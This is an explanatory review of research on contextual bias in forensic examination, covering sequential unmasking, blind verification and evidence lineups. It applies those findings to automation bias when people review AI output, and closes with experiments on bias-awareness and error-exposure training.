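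In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) tested whether the order of information affects the final conclusion. They asked 308 people, most of whom had no experience of this work, to assess the risk that a man convicted of rape would reoffend. Participants scored the man on four items of a standard risk scale. They then learned that the correct score meant a below-average risk, and said whether they would rate his risk the same, higher or lower.

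One group saw only the facts needed for the scale. Before scoring the man, a second group also saw details that the scale does not use, chosen to make him seem dangerous. A third group saw those details after scoring him but before making their final assessment, as they would in sequential unmasking. In the first group, 48% departed from the scale's result, nearly always upwards, compared with 76% in the second and 72% in the third. Departures were therefore 28 percentage points less common when the details were withheld, but only four points less common when they were delayed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers calculated that the data were about 7.5 times as likely if the delay had no effect as if it helped. When they excluded participants who had filled in the scale incorrectly, this ratio fell to 2.75, which is only weak evidence that the delay had no effect.

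Those incorrect scales are weak evidence that sequencing had an effect. Of the participants who had not yet seen the irrelevant details, 79% filled in the scale correctly, compared with 68% of those who had. The experiment was not designed for this comparison, and the second group also had more to read. But the difference fits the idea that sequencing protects the judgment people make before they see the biasing information, but not the judgment they make afterward.

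A similar experiment, *Blind to the Truth?*, had 467 participants score an alleged victim's statement on four criteria and then judge its overall credibility. The case details had no effect on the scores, regardless of when participants saw them, so there was no bias to prevent at that step. But the details strongly influenced the final judgment, and showing them later did not reduce that influence.

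Kukucka and Quigley-McBride defended LSU-E against the first of these experiments in a commentary. They objected that LSU-E would remove irrelevant details instead of showing them later, and that real assessors never learn the correct score. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that forensic psychologists have wide discretion over which information to use, and that German law requires them to assess the individual case as well as apply a scale. They had revealed the score in the experiment to give all participants the same starting point.

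Both objections have some force. Participants whose scores the details had distorted received the correct score before their final assessment, which also removed one way sequencing could have helped. More importantly, the experiment didn't limit how far people could depart from the score, and LSU added limits on later changes that the 2008 proposal lacked. Oberlader and Verschuere agree that researchers still need to test experts and the complete LSU-E procedure. Even so, their result is evidence against the idea that a first judgment will hold by itself once the biasing information arrives, which matters for judge-first review of AI output too.

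*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* reports a study in which participants had to determine the manner of death in cases of a single gunshot wound. Those who first drew a conclusion from the autopsy changed it to fit the circumstances of the death, and the order of the information made no difference. The autopsy reveals relatively little about the manner of death in such cases, so the circumstances may well deserve more weight, and participants may have been right to change their minds. Order should also matter little when the autopsy is conclusive, so sequencing has most to offer when the autopsy is informative but not conclusive.

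The rest of the support for LSU-E is inferred from research on order effects, in which what people learn first shapes how they interpret what comes later. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes the aim as having experts form an opinion from the actual data before they learn the context. This is plausible, but a wrong first opinion also shapes later interpretation. An examiner who misreads a smudged print at first may stick with the mistake even after seeing a reference print that should have corrected it, and a rule against revising the first reading would make that worse.

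### Case managers and blind checks

The simplest way to protect examiners from irrelevant information is to withhold it. The 2008 proposal gives this job to a case manager, who knows the whole case, talks to the police and decides what to test. The examiner receives only what the task requires. An examiner who has not heard of a confession cannot be swayed by it, so this safeguard needs less experimental support than sequencing does, provided the information stays hidden. Krane and colleagues worried that case managers might reveal details, and suggested a formal barrier between them and the analysts.

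A case manager cannot remove all biasing information, because the examiner needs some of it. A handwriting examiner has to look at the words of a threatening letter to study the handwriting, and those words may influence the examiner. The suspect's sample is also both necessary and biasing, so LSU controls when the examiner sees it.

In blind re-examination, a second examiner repeats the work without knowing what the first one concluded. The Mayfield match got the ordinary kind of check, by verifiers who knew that a colleague had already identified Mayfield. Kukucka (2022), in a presentation on cognitive bias, cites a field study by Mattijssen and colleagues of bullet and cartridge comparisons. Verifiers who knew the first conclusion disagreed with it 12.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for those who did not know it. If the two sets of cases were alike, knowing the first conclusion removed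 about 70% of the disagreements.

These figures come from real casework, so nobody knows which examiner was right, and some of the extra disagreements may have been mistakes by the second examiner. But the figures suggest that an ordinary check provides much less independent confirmation than a court might assume. A laboratory that uses blind checks also needs a good way to resolve disagreements, because automatically deferring to the senior examiner would defeat the purpose of the checks.

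### Evidence lineups

In an evidence lineup, or filler-control procedure, the examiner compares the crime scene print with several prints, one from the suspect and the rest, called fillers, from people who are known not to be the source. An examiner who hears about a confession has no reason to favour any one print, because they don't know which is the suspect's. A match to a filler is certainly a mistake, so fillers also act as seeded errors and allow a laboratory to estimate how often its examiners are wrong.

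Quigley-McBride and Wells (2017) presented the first results on whether lineups reduce contextual bias in *Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination*. They published the full study in 2018. They gave novices suggestive information about a case and found that a lineup neutralised its effect on the novices' fingerprint comparisons. Quigley-McBride (2020) replicated and extended this study in *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias*. A second experiment used lineups only to verify matches, so a laboratory would not have to build one for every comparison. In both experiments, lineups reduced the effect of the suggestive information and made novices less likely to match an innocent suspect's print to the crime.

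*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) gives detailed figures on the drawbacks of lineups. The researchers randomly assigned 347 students to compare crime scene prints either with the suspect's print alone or with a lineup of the suspect's print and three fillers. Each student judged eight sets, and the suspect was the source in half of them. Students who chose a filler learned immediately that they were wrong.

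| Student's answer | Suspect is the source, single print | Suspect is the source, lineup | Suspect is innocent, single print | Suspect is innocent, lineup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Match to a filler | n/a | 40.8% | n/a | 60.1% |
| No match | 32.3% | 20.7% | 64.3% | 26.7% |

The lineup cut false matches to innocent suspects by almost two thirds, but it did not make the students more cautious. When the suspect was innocent, they declared a match to someone 73.3% of the time with a lineup, about twice as often as with a single print. Most of these false matches were to fillers. The students also made many fewer correct matches with the lineup.

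If half of all suspects are the source of the print, as in this experiment, a match to the suspect would be right 74% of the time with a lineup and 65% with a single print. An answer of "no match" would be right 56% of the time with a lineup and 67% with a single print. So a lineup makes incriminating evidence stronger and exonerating evidence weaker. The feedback was supposed to reduce overconfidence, but students who used lineups were more overconfident in their matches than those who used single prints, and the same was true of forensic science students in a second experiment. Neither result bears directly on contextual bias, because the experiments compared lineups with single prints and didn't include a suggestive story about the suspect.

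The students matched more than a third of innocent suspects, so their results are a poor guide to laboratory practice. *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* reports a test with 43 experienced examiners. They made few errors with or without lineups, and lineups occasionally exposed an error that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But with lineups, the examiners also made fewer correct identifications and called more comparisons inconclusive. Since experts make few false matches, fillers can divert few of them from innocent suspects, but lineups still reduce correct identifications. Lineups may therefore be most useful for occasional checks and for disciplines with high or unknown error rates.

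### What laboratories object to

Many objections concern information that examiners need. To judge whether two samples share a source, an examiner may have to know a sample's age or the conditions it came from. ISHI News' *Balancing Effort and Ease*, which announces a workshop for DNA specialists, warns that keeping examiners from knowing anything about the case can harm both the workflow and the interpretation. It recommends weighing the effort of each safeguard against the risk, and suggests that examiners trained in cognitive bias can help find the balance. This is a more modest and probably more realistic purpose for awareness training than making people unbiased.

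Examiners also disagree about what counts as relevant. In Thompson's research, some bloodstain analysts thought they should interpret only the pattern, while others wanted to use witness statements and pathology reports to work out what had happened. Thompson recommends keeping these two analyses separate, so that a court can tell which conclusions come from the blood itself. In 2015 the National Commission on Forensic Science, an American advisory body, unanimously adopted a definition under which information is relevant to a task only if it helps the examiner draw conclusions from the physical evidence by correctly applying an accepted method. The age of a sample can be relevant under this definition, but a confession is not.

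The death of George Floyd is a harder case. Before the autopsy, the pathologist chose not to watch the video of a police officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer object in their *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka* (2021) that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a pivotal starting point for the investigation, and that nobody should hide them at any stage. They suggest that investigators imagine the same events with the people's identities changed and ask whether they would still reach the same conclusion. They would use this exercise alongside LSU-E to find out which facts are biasing. However, an investigator has to do it honestly after learning those facts, so it has some of the weakness of introspection.

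Other objections are about money, staff and time. A laboratory with two fingerprint examiners may have nobody to act as case manager, and a blind check takes longer than glancing over a colleague's notes. It also takes work to find lineup fillers that resemble the crime scene print closely enough to test an expert. Thompson interviewed 56 laboratory directors and section heads from 11 agencies around the world, and found that some laboratories were already successfully using procedures that others had dismissed as impractical. In some disciplines the work went faster, because examiners no longer read irrelevant details. NIJ's *Triaging Cases* (2023), a webinar from the research agency of the US Justice Department, presents case management mainly as a way to deal with backlogs, so even a laboratory that isn't worried about bias may have reason to appoint a case manager.

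These replies are more convincing for large laboratories. In a small one, examiners can complete the LSU-E worksheet themselves, but an examiner who rates how biasing a confession is has already read it. The worksheet can then help them order the relevant information but not avoid the irrelevant information. A cheaper measure would be to remove questions about the suspect's history from the form that police fill in when they submit evidence.

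### How far laboratories have adopted them

Most of the changes came after official criticism. In 2009, the US National Research Council faulted forensic scientists for doing too little about bias. The FBI's laboratory had moved towards a more linear approach after the Mayfield error, partly because the Justice Department's inspector general had found circular reasoning in the case. In New Zealand, the main forensic agency developed a procedure for managing context in bloodstain work and ran a successful trial of it. The trial tested whether the procedure was workable, not whether it made conclusions more accurate.

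The best available count of US laboratories using procedures such as sequential unmasking is from a survey that Thompson presented in 2016. Of the 488 members of the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors, 174 replied. Most respondents recognised contextual bias as a potential problem, but the majority of laboratories had not introduced such procedures. Directors who cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer, so the true share of laboratories using them may have been even lower. Quigley-McBride wrote in 2020 that no research-based solution was in consistent use. In 2022, Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote that a growing number of laboratories used linear sequential unmasking, although few had published accounts of how they did it. There seems to be no later count showing how common these procedures are in 2026.

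Laboratories have a reason to adopt the procedures even without proof that they work. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's testimony after learning that the expert had followed procedures to reduce bias. According to CSAFE, Quigley-McBride was still looking for laboratories to join the worksheet's initial testing when it came out. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) tells laboratories that LSU-E is "still effective when used at any point in the analyst's workflow", but cites no trial with working analysts to support this.

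## Does AI output bias people as case details bias forensic examiners?

Fingerprint examiners have reviewed computer output for decades. They enter a crime scene print into a database system, which searches millions of stored prints and returns the most similar ones, ranked by score. An examiner then compares the crime scene print with the top candidates, typically 10 to 20, and decides whether any is a match.

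### Shuffled fingerprint lists

To test whether the ranking of candidate prints influences examiners, Dror and colleagues placed 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each in the normal casework of 23 examiners. When a list included the matching print, the researchers put it at or near the top or bottom. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. They were also more likely to miss the matching print when it was lower down, and sometimes chose a wrong one near the top instead. The scores shown next to the prints made no difference.

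Because the researchers moved the prints at random, these effects must come from the ranking. But in an ordinary list, the ranking is good evidence. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, point out that if 95% of matches are ranked first, examiners may pay less attention to the other candidates or skip them. That habit saves time in ordinary casework, and it misled examiners in the experiment partly because the researchers had made the ranking meaningless. Moray's defence of sensible reliance therefore covers an examiner who only glanced at the fourteenth print, but not one who studied the first print and wrongly declared a match.

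Fingerprint examiners miss true matches more often than they declare false ones. In an FBI study that Gibb and Riemen cite, examiners missed 7.5% of true matches and had a false positive rate of 0.1%. Shuffling the list of candidate prints, as the LSU-E worksheet recommends, should spread examiners' attention more evenly. It would also slow them down, since the matching print in a shuffled list of 15 is on average the eighth one they reach. The Dutch national police have considered shuffling the list and removing the scores, but Gibb and Riemen think this needs more research.

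### Random scores on faces

Cecelia Stewart and Jeff Kukucka (2025) tested the influence of both a computer's score and a suspect's history on 149 American adults, who presumably had no training in comparing faces. Each participant compared a surveillance picture of a criminal with three faces that a face recognition program had supposedly found, rated how similar each was from 1 to 7, and then picked the culprit or answered "none of them". In one task, each face came with a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. In the other, it came with a piece of biography. The researchers assigned the scores and biographies at random, and all the candidates were presumably innocent.

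| What came with the face | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Past convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Service in the US Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The computer's scores changed how similar people found the faces, but not whom they identified. A criminal record had a smaller effect on the similarity ratings, but the man with the record received about half of the identifications. This experiment is therefore good evidence that a computer's score can influence perception, but it doesn't provide any evidence that the score leads people to accuse the wrong person.

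One possible reason is that all three scores were high. If the program's weakest candidate scores 84 out of 100, a participant could reasonably suspect any of the three. Nobody saw the faces without scores, so the experiment can't show whether the scores made people readier to pick someone. In the task with scores, 74% picked someone, compared with 57% in the task with biographies, but people in a pilot study had also rated the faces in the task with scores as more similar to the culprit.

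The faces with scores were also all white and the faces with biographies all black, while most participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to tell apart, and harder judgments are easier to bias, so the race of the faces may explain why scores and biographies had different effects. The participants also paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had seen, and about 22 identified a man who had been in prison at the time of the crime. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude people who failed the check but kept them because so many failed. They argue, plausibly, that inattention usually weakens effects. Inattention might also explain why the scores did not affect identifications.

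Other experiments have found an effect on decisions. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes one in which made-up verdicts from a face recognition system swayed people's answers even though the researchers had asked them to ignore the verdicts.

### Are experts on real tasks less biased?

Participants in online experiments have little reason to care whether they judge a face correctly. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) think this lack of motivation may explain why studies of automation bias disagree. Their *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* reviewed experiments on explainable AI, which gives people reasons or evidence for its recommendations. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not.

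Five of the studies that found it used paid online workers, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant knowledge, such as medical students, but gave them tasks unlike their real work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks. (These groups make ten studies with bias instead of nine, so the counts are approximate.)

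The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from a handful of studies that differed in many ways. Most of the studies that found bias also asked for predictions about the future, which are harder than judgments about the present. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that bias depends on effort, because people with no stake in a task do as little as they can. If so, expertise only partly protects reviewers, and an expert bored by a day of approving routine outputs may behave much like an online worker.

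Experts can still be misled on a realistic task. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, after a two-week break, with estimates from a real AI system that was highly accurate on about half of the images. Their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI.

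The researchers also counted how often the AI led experts to change their minds about whether a sample was above 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one type of DNA test. This happened in 67 of the 560 judgments made with the AI. The expert corrected a mistake in 29 of them and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, even though the AI improved the average estimate.

Those 38 judgments are about 7% of the total, and Rosbach and colleagues report that share as the rate of automation bias. The total includes images on which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate when it was wrong must be higher. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and some experts would probably have changed their answers anyway. A ten-second time limit did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it raised the average error of the resulting estimates from 19 to 28 percentage points.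 More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

Skill at the particular task may matter more than professional background. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%.

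Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education and familiarity with AI explain the difference. But the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds without advice or time pressure, they were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of education from that of skill at recognising aircraft. Nor can it rule out the effect of three more years of public exposure to AI, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

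### A machine's answer is more like a colleague's than a confession

A laboratory loses nothing by hiding a confession from a fingerprint examiner, but hiding an AI's output can make a reviewer less accurate. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), 110 Londoners judged whether 160 pairs of photographs showed the same person. They judged each pair alone and then again with the output of a real face recognition system. The system was right about every pair, and participants knew that it had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Its output made them more accurate, but they often overruled it and nobody matched its perfect score.

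AI output is more like a previous examiner's conclusion than like case details, and both are usually good evidence. Blind checks withhold the previous conclusion only to get an independent second opinion. Whether to hide an AI's output likewise depends on the purpose of the review. Reviewers who have to reach the best possible answer should see the output at some point, but those checking whether the system is right need to form a judgment without it.

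Even a reviewer who should use the system's output can count it twice, as a jury can with a confession. Suppose the odds are 1 to 100 that a man is the person in a surveillance picture before anyone compares the faces. The reviewer's own comparison multiplies those odds by 10, and the system's output, which is independent of the comparison, multiplies them by 50. The odds are then 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. Now suppose the reviewer sees the output first, and the faces look more alike as a result, so the comparison seems to multiply the odds by 40 instead of 10. The reviewer then arrives at 20 to 1, or 95%, from the same evidence, because the output is counted once directly and again through its effect on the comparison.

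The similarity ratings in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment suggest that this can happen, since participants were supposed to rate only how alike the faces looked. The forensic advice to examine the evidence first therefore still applies, although the reason for hiding the information permanently does not. Stewart and Kukucka suggest either hiding the scores altogether or revealing them after the user has recorded a decision and documenting any later change.

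Recording a decision first may lead people to give the AI too little weight. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a computer program's prediction. They changed only a minority of their predictions. They knew the program was right just 68% of the time, so they had good reason not to defer to it. But the people in Mueller and colleagues' study, who also answered before seeing the output, had much less reason to resist it. In the aircraft study, where people also answered first, both groups rejected right advice from the AI more often than they accepted wrong advice. None of these experiments compared answering before seeing the AI's output with answering after, so they can't show that answering first caused the reluctance.

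The form of the output also matters. Mueller and colleagues showed some participants a similarity score from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as a match, and others only the word "match" or "mismatch". Both groups were equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match" and so missed more of the pairs that showed different people. Borderline verdicts also changed their confidence as much as clear ones did, while those who saw scores gave borderline results less weight. The researchers tested the two groups in consecutive experiments without random assignment, so other differences may have contributed.

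This result complicates the advice to remove scores. The scores in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment were random and could only mislead, whereas a real score can help a reviewer judge when to doubt the system. A laboratory that removes the score but leaves the verdict may make automation bias worse.

### When the output is what the reviewer has to judge

A lawyer cannot check an AI's summary of a witness interview without reading the summary, and the same is true of a programmer checking AI-written code. Handwriting examiners have a similar problem with threatening letters, but in much office work this problem is normal when people review AI output.

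Reviewers of AI output also face influences that a fingerprint list does not have. In the opinion piece *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*, Niki Osborne, who studies cognitive bias at New Zealand's public health and forensic science institute, worries about how well AI writes. Osborne points out that people tend to find text more credible when it is easy to read, and that a polished summary may hide incomplete or faulty reasoning. The piece does not test this effect on reviewers.

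Effort also matters, because correcting a draft takes more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. Hiding information from reviewers would not solve the problem of effort, since a reviewer can recognise a mistake and still not bother to fix it.

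The forensic principle of starting with the source remains useful. The lawyer can read the interview and note the main points before opening the summary. Those notes may also reveal omissions that even a careful reading of the summary alone would miss. This takes much of the time that the AI was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for a sample of the work or for documents where a mistake would be serious. When there is no source, as with a marketing slogan, the reviewer can first write down what a good answer must contain. An organisation can also hide information that the reviewer doesn't need, such as a note that a senior colleague has already approved the draft.

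### When the system is better than the reviewer

Sequential unmasking can keep an examiner's own reading of the evidence independent without making it accurate. That independence is worth protecting if the examiner is good at the task, but many reviewers are not. Mueller and colleagues note that people comparing unfamiliar faces are often only 70–80% accurate, and cite a study in which passport officers did no better than untrained people.

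Letting a reviewer overrule a more accurate system can add errors, even if the reviewer judges independently. In an invented example, a system is wrong on 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer working alone is wrong on 200. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer will disagree with the system on 16 of its 20 errors, but also on 196 of the 980 cases it got right. The reviewer is therefore right in only 16 of their 212 disagreements, or about 8%. If the reviewer's answer is always used, total errors rise from 20 to 200.

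The 212 disagreements are still useful because they include 16 of the system's 20 errors. An organisation with a more reliable way of settling a case, such as checking fingerprints after a doubtful face match, could apply it to those cases and leave the other 788 alone. It would then use the independent judgment only to choose which cases to check further.

The benefit shrinks if people and systems make the same mistakes. Mueller and colleagues asked a separate group of 111 people to rate how similar the faces in each pair looked. For pairs that showed the same person, these ratings had a correlation of about 0.5 with the system's scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People and the system therefore tend to find some of the same faces difficult, so a reviewer would probably catch fewer than 16 of the 20 errors, even if the procedure kept the two judgments completely separate.

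## Has training about bias changed people's judgments in experiments?

In the late 1990s, psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who had introduced the concept of automation bias in 1996, led experiments on whether teaching people about bias improves their judgments. The training helped students somewhat but made no detectable difference to professional pilots. Forensic scientists have apparently never tested whether such training improves examiners' conclusions.

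### Students in a simulated cockpit

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies, gives the fullest account of the student experiments. The first study measured the bias before anyone tried to reduce it. Eighty students flew a simple computer simulation, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

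The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who had never had one missed 0.18 of them. The aid also gave six directions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 without it.

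On average, these students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They also knew that the gauges were perfect, but still followed the aid when the two disagreed. This is discouraging for any training whose main message is that the system makes mistakes, since the students already believed that.

In the second study, Skitka and colleagues tried to reduce the bias. This time all 144 students had the aid, and they flew four short flights, with 48 students flying alone and 96 in pairs. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directions. Before the flights, the experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's directions against the instruments, and a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check every direction, but first learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, which leads to omission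 and commission errors. They were also taught how to avoid both kinds of error.

| Instruction | Wrong directions followed, out of six | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must check the aid, plus a lesson on automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

The second and third groups differed only in the lesson, so the best measure of what awareness training added is the gap between them, which was 0.72 fewer commission errors out of six. The larger gap of 1.25 between the first and third groups reflects both the lesson and the order to check.

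Skitka concluded that the lesson worked and the order to check did not, since the third group made significantly fewer errors than either of the others. But the statistics in the report do not fit together. The test statistic for the differences among the three groups is 12.80, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. The averages and standard deviations printed beside it imply a value of only about 3.8. (The statistic is a ratio, and 12.80 is close to what its numerator should be, so someone may have copied the wrong number.)

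With the lower value, differences this large among the three groups would still arise by chance only about 3% of the time, and the gap between the first and third groups remains statistically significant. The gap of 0.72 is not significant, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 more errors with the lesson to 1.6 fewer. So the experiment is decent evidence that the lesson and the order together reduce commission errors, but weak evidence that the lesson does so alone.

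Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and the instructions did not significantly change them. A 1998 conference abstract states that omission errors fell among the students, but the NASA report and the abstract of the journal article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick both report a fall only in commission errors. The NASA report's version is more trustworthy because it also describes the analysis.

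A student who gets a wrong direction at least knows when to check and which gauge to look at. To avoid missing an event, the student has to keep watching every gauge while also steering. Training can make people willing to do that, but it does not give them more attention.

Half the students in each group also saw the word "Verify" next to every direction. The word had no effect on either kind of error. It appeared with right and wrong directions alike, so it gave no hint about which ones to doubt, and students may soon have stopped noticing it.

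Having a partner did not help either. In the pairs, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped to watch the instruments, and both were responsible for catching problems. The second student also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Skitka suggests that people may try less hard when they share a task, and cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes in groups of three as they did alone. The partners also saw the same directions from the aid, unlike the second examiner in a blind check.

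The training was very brief. The students heard the lesson as part of the spoken instructions, then had five minutes of practice before the flights began. A longer course might do more. But the setup may also have favored the training, because the lesson was still fresh and students who had just heard about two kinds of error could probably guess that the experimenter would look for them.

The experiment also favoured training because a student who looked at the right gauge always got the right answer, so the lesson was unlikely to make anyone overrule a good direction. Someone checking an AI's reading of a scan can compare it only with their own reading, which may be worse than the AI's. The experiment therefore tested whether a lesson makes people look, but not whether it helps them judge what they see.

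### Professional pilots

*Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, 2001) reports a companion study of professional crews in a simulated cockpit. Neither training about automation bias nor a prompt to verify automated information had any effect. Pilots' performance on the experimental flights depended mostly on how well they had done on a control flight and on how important the event was.

The crews also showed what Mosier calls phantom memory. After a false engine fire alert from the automation, pilots remembered other signs of a fire that had never appeared. A pilot with this false memory will think the decision rested on several pieces of evidence and will have no reason to suspect automation bias.

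Several explanations could reconcile the two studies. Pilots are already taught to cross-check their instruments, so they may learn little from a reminder. Their habits are also much older than those of a student who first used the simulation an hour earlier, and may be harder to change. The effect in students may also have been partly due to chance.

The study of pilots was also small, with 48 pilots flying in 24 two-person crews. With 12 trained crews and 12 untrained ones, an effect as large as the gap between the first and third student groups would have reached statistical significance less than half the time. Splitting the crews into more than two groups would have lowered that chance. The result rules out a dramatic improvement but not a modest one.

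In an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka said there were no quick and easy answers, and suggested that the most immediate step was to point out potential errors during training.

### Is it true that training cannot prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The two studies above let us assess this much-cited conclusion.

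The studies support the review if preventing the bias means getting rid of it. The best-instructed students still followed 43% of the wrong directions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at a gauge. But many readers will take the review's sentence to mean that training is useless, and the student experiment contradicts that. *Check the box!*, a 2023 paper on reducing automation bias in AI-based hiring, cites the same experiment as evidence that instruction about the bias helps. Both descriptions of the experiment are defensible, but a manager who read only one could misjudge how much training helps.

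In two experiments, brief lessons about automation bias reduced commission errors in one group of novices, did not measurably help professionals, and did not reduce omission errors in either group. "Cannot" is too strong a word for these results, especially since the experiment that found no detectable effect was small. The results also don't apply to kinds of training that neither study tried.

Telling people about a system's specific errors can stop some of its bias from passing to them. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment on finding mines with automatic target recognition, some participants learned how often the system raised false alarms and others did not. When the system raised many false alarms, the uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine themselves, even though mines were no more common. The informed participants' threshold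 for reporting a mine hardly changed, though a steady threshold does not necessarily mean more correct answers. The information they received was closer to AI-literacy training than to awareness training.

The review also concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency. People who practice with a system that works nearly all the time mostly learn that it works. Manzey's own laboratory in Berlin had been studying the effect of including failures in practice.

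### Practising on the system's failures

Error-exposure training might work better than a lecture because people may not accept that they are fallible until they have been caught making a mistake. In the Berlin experiments, engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, such as a valve in the oxygen supply, an automated aid raised an alarm and offered a diagnosis. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, which each showed a reading for ten seconds. Because every fault had known symptoms, the researchers could list the readings that a proper check required and see from the log which ones a student had opened.

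The first of these experiments, by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey, had 24 participants. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, and the others were only told that it could fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but it is much less clear that they made fewer commission errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants, or five people, followed a wrong diagnosis at the end. With two groups of equal size, even a four-to-one split would not have been statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that exposure to errors changes how people check, but it provides almost no evidence about whether it changes how often they are wrong.

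Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied a different failure, missed alarms, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). They warned all their students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students. These students had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each session how they had done. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly. Both groups then ran the system for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and, at the end, gave one wrong diagnosis.

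*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) studied a larger group of 88 students. All had spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had passed a test. The researchers also warned them always to cross-check the aid. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before the wrong diagnosis that the researchers were studying.

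| Experiment | Failure met beforehand | Error measured later | Warned only | Warned and exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed alarms | Missing the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed alarms | Missing the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed alarms | Following a wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |
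| Reichenbach and colleagues | A wrong diagnosis | Following a later wrong diagnosis | 20% | 5% |

Some students received only a plain warning that the aid could fail and that they should check it. In the smaller experiment, 80% of them still missed the first fault that came without an alarm. Students who were also exposed to failures did much better. Because every student heard the warning, the experiments cannot show whether it helped.

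Missed alarms in training did not reduce commission errors. Students who had encountered them looked at more readings when all seemed well (19 a minute, compared with 14), but checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the other students. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings that a full check required. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, people who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely between alarms. Participants seem to have learned to distrust only the function of the aid that they had seen fail.

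Bahner and colleagues see this as a good sign in one respect, since people should trust each function according to its record. But it also means that training has to include practice with every kind of failure that matters. A lawyer who has practised on AI summaries containing invented facts may become good at spotting them and still not notice when a summary leaves out an important admission.

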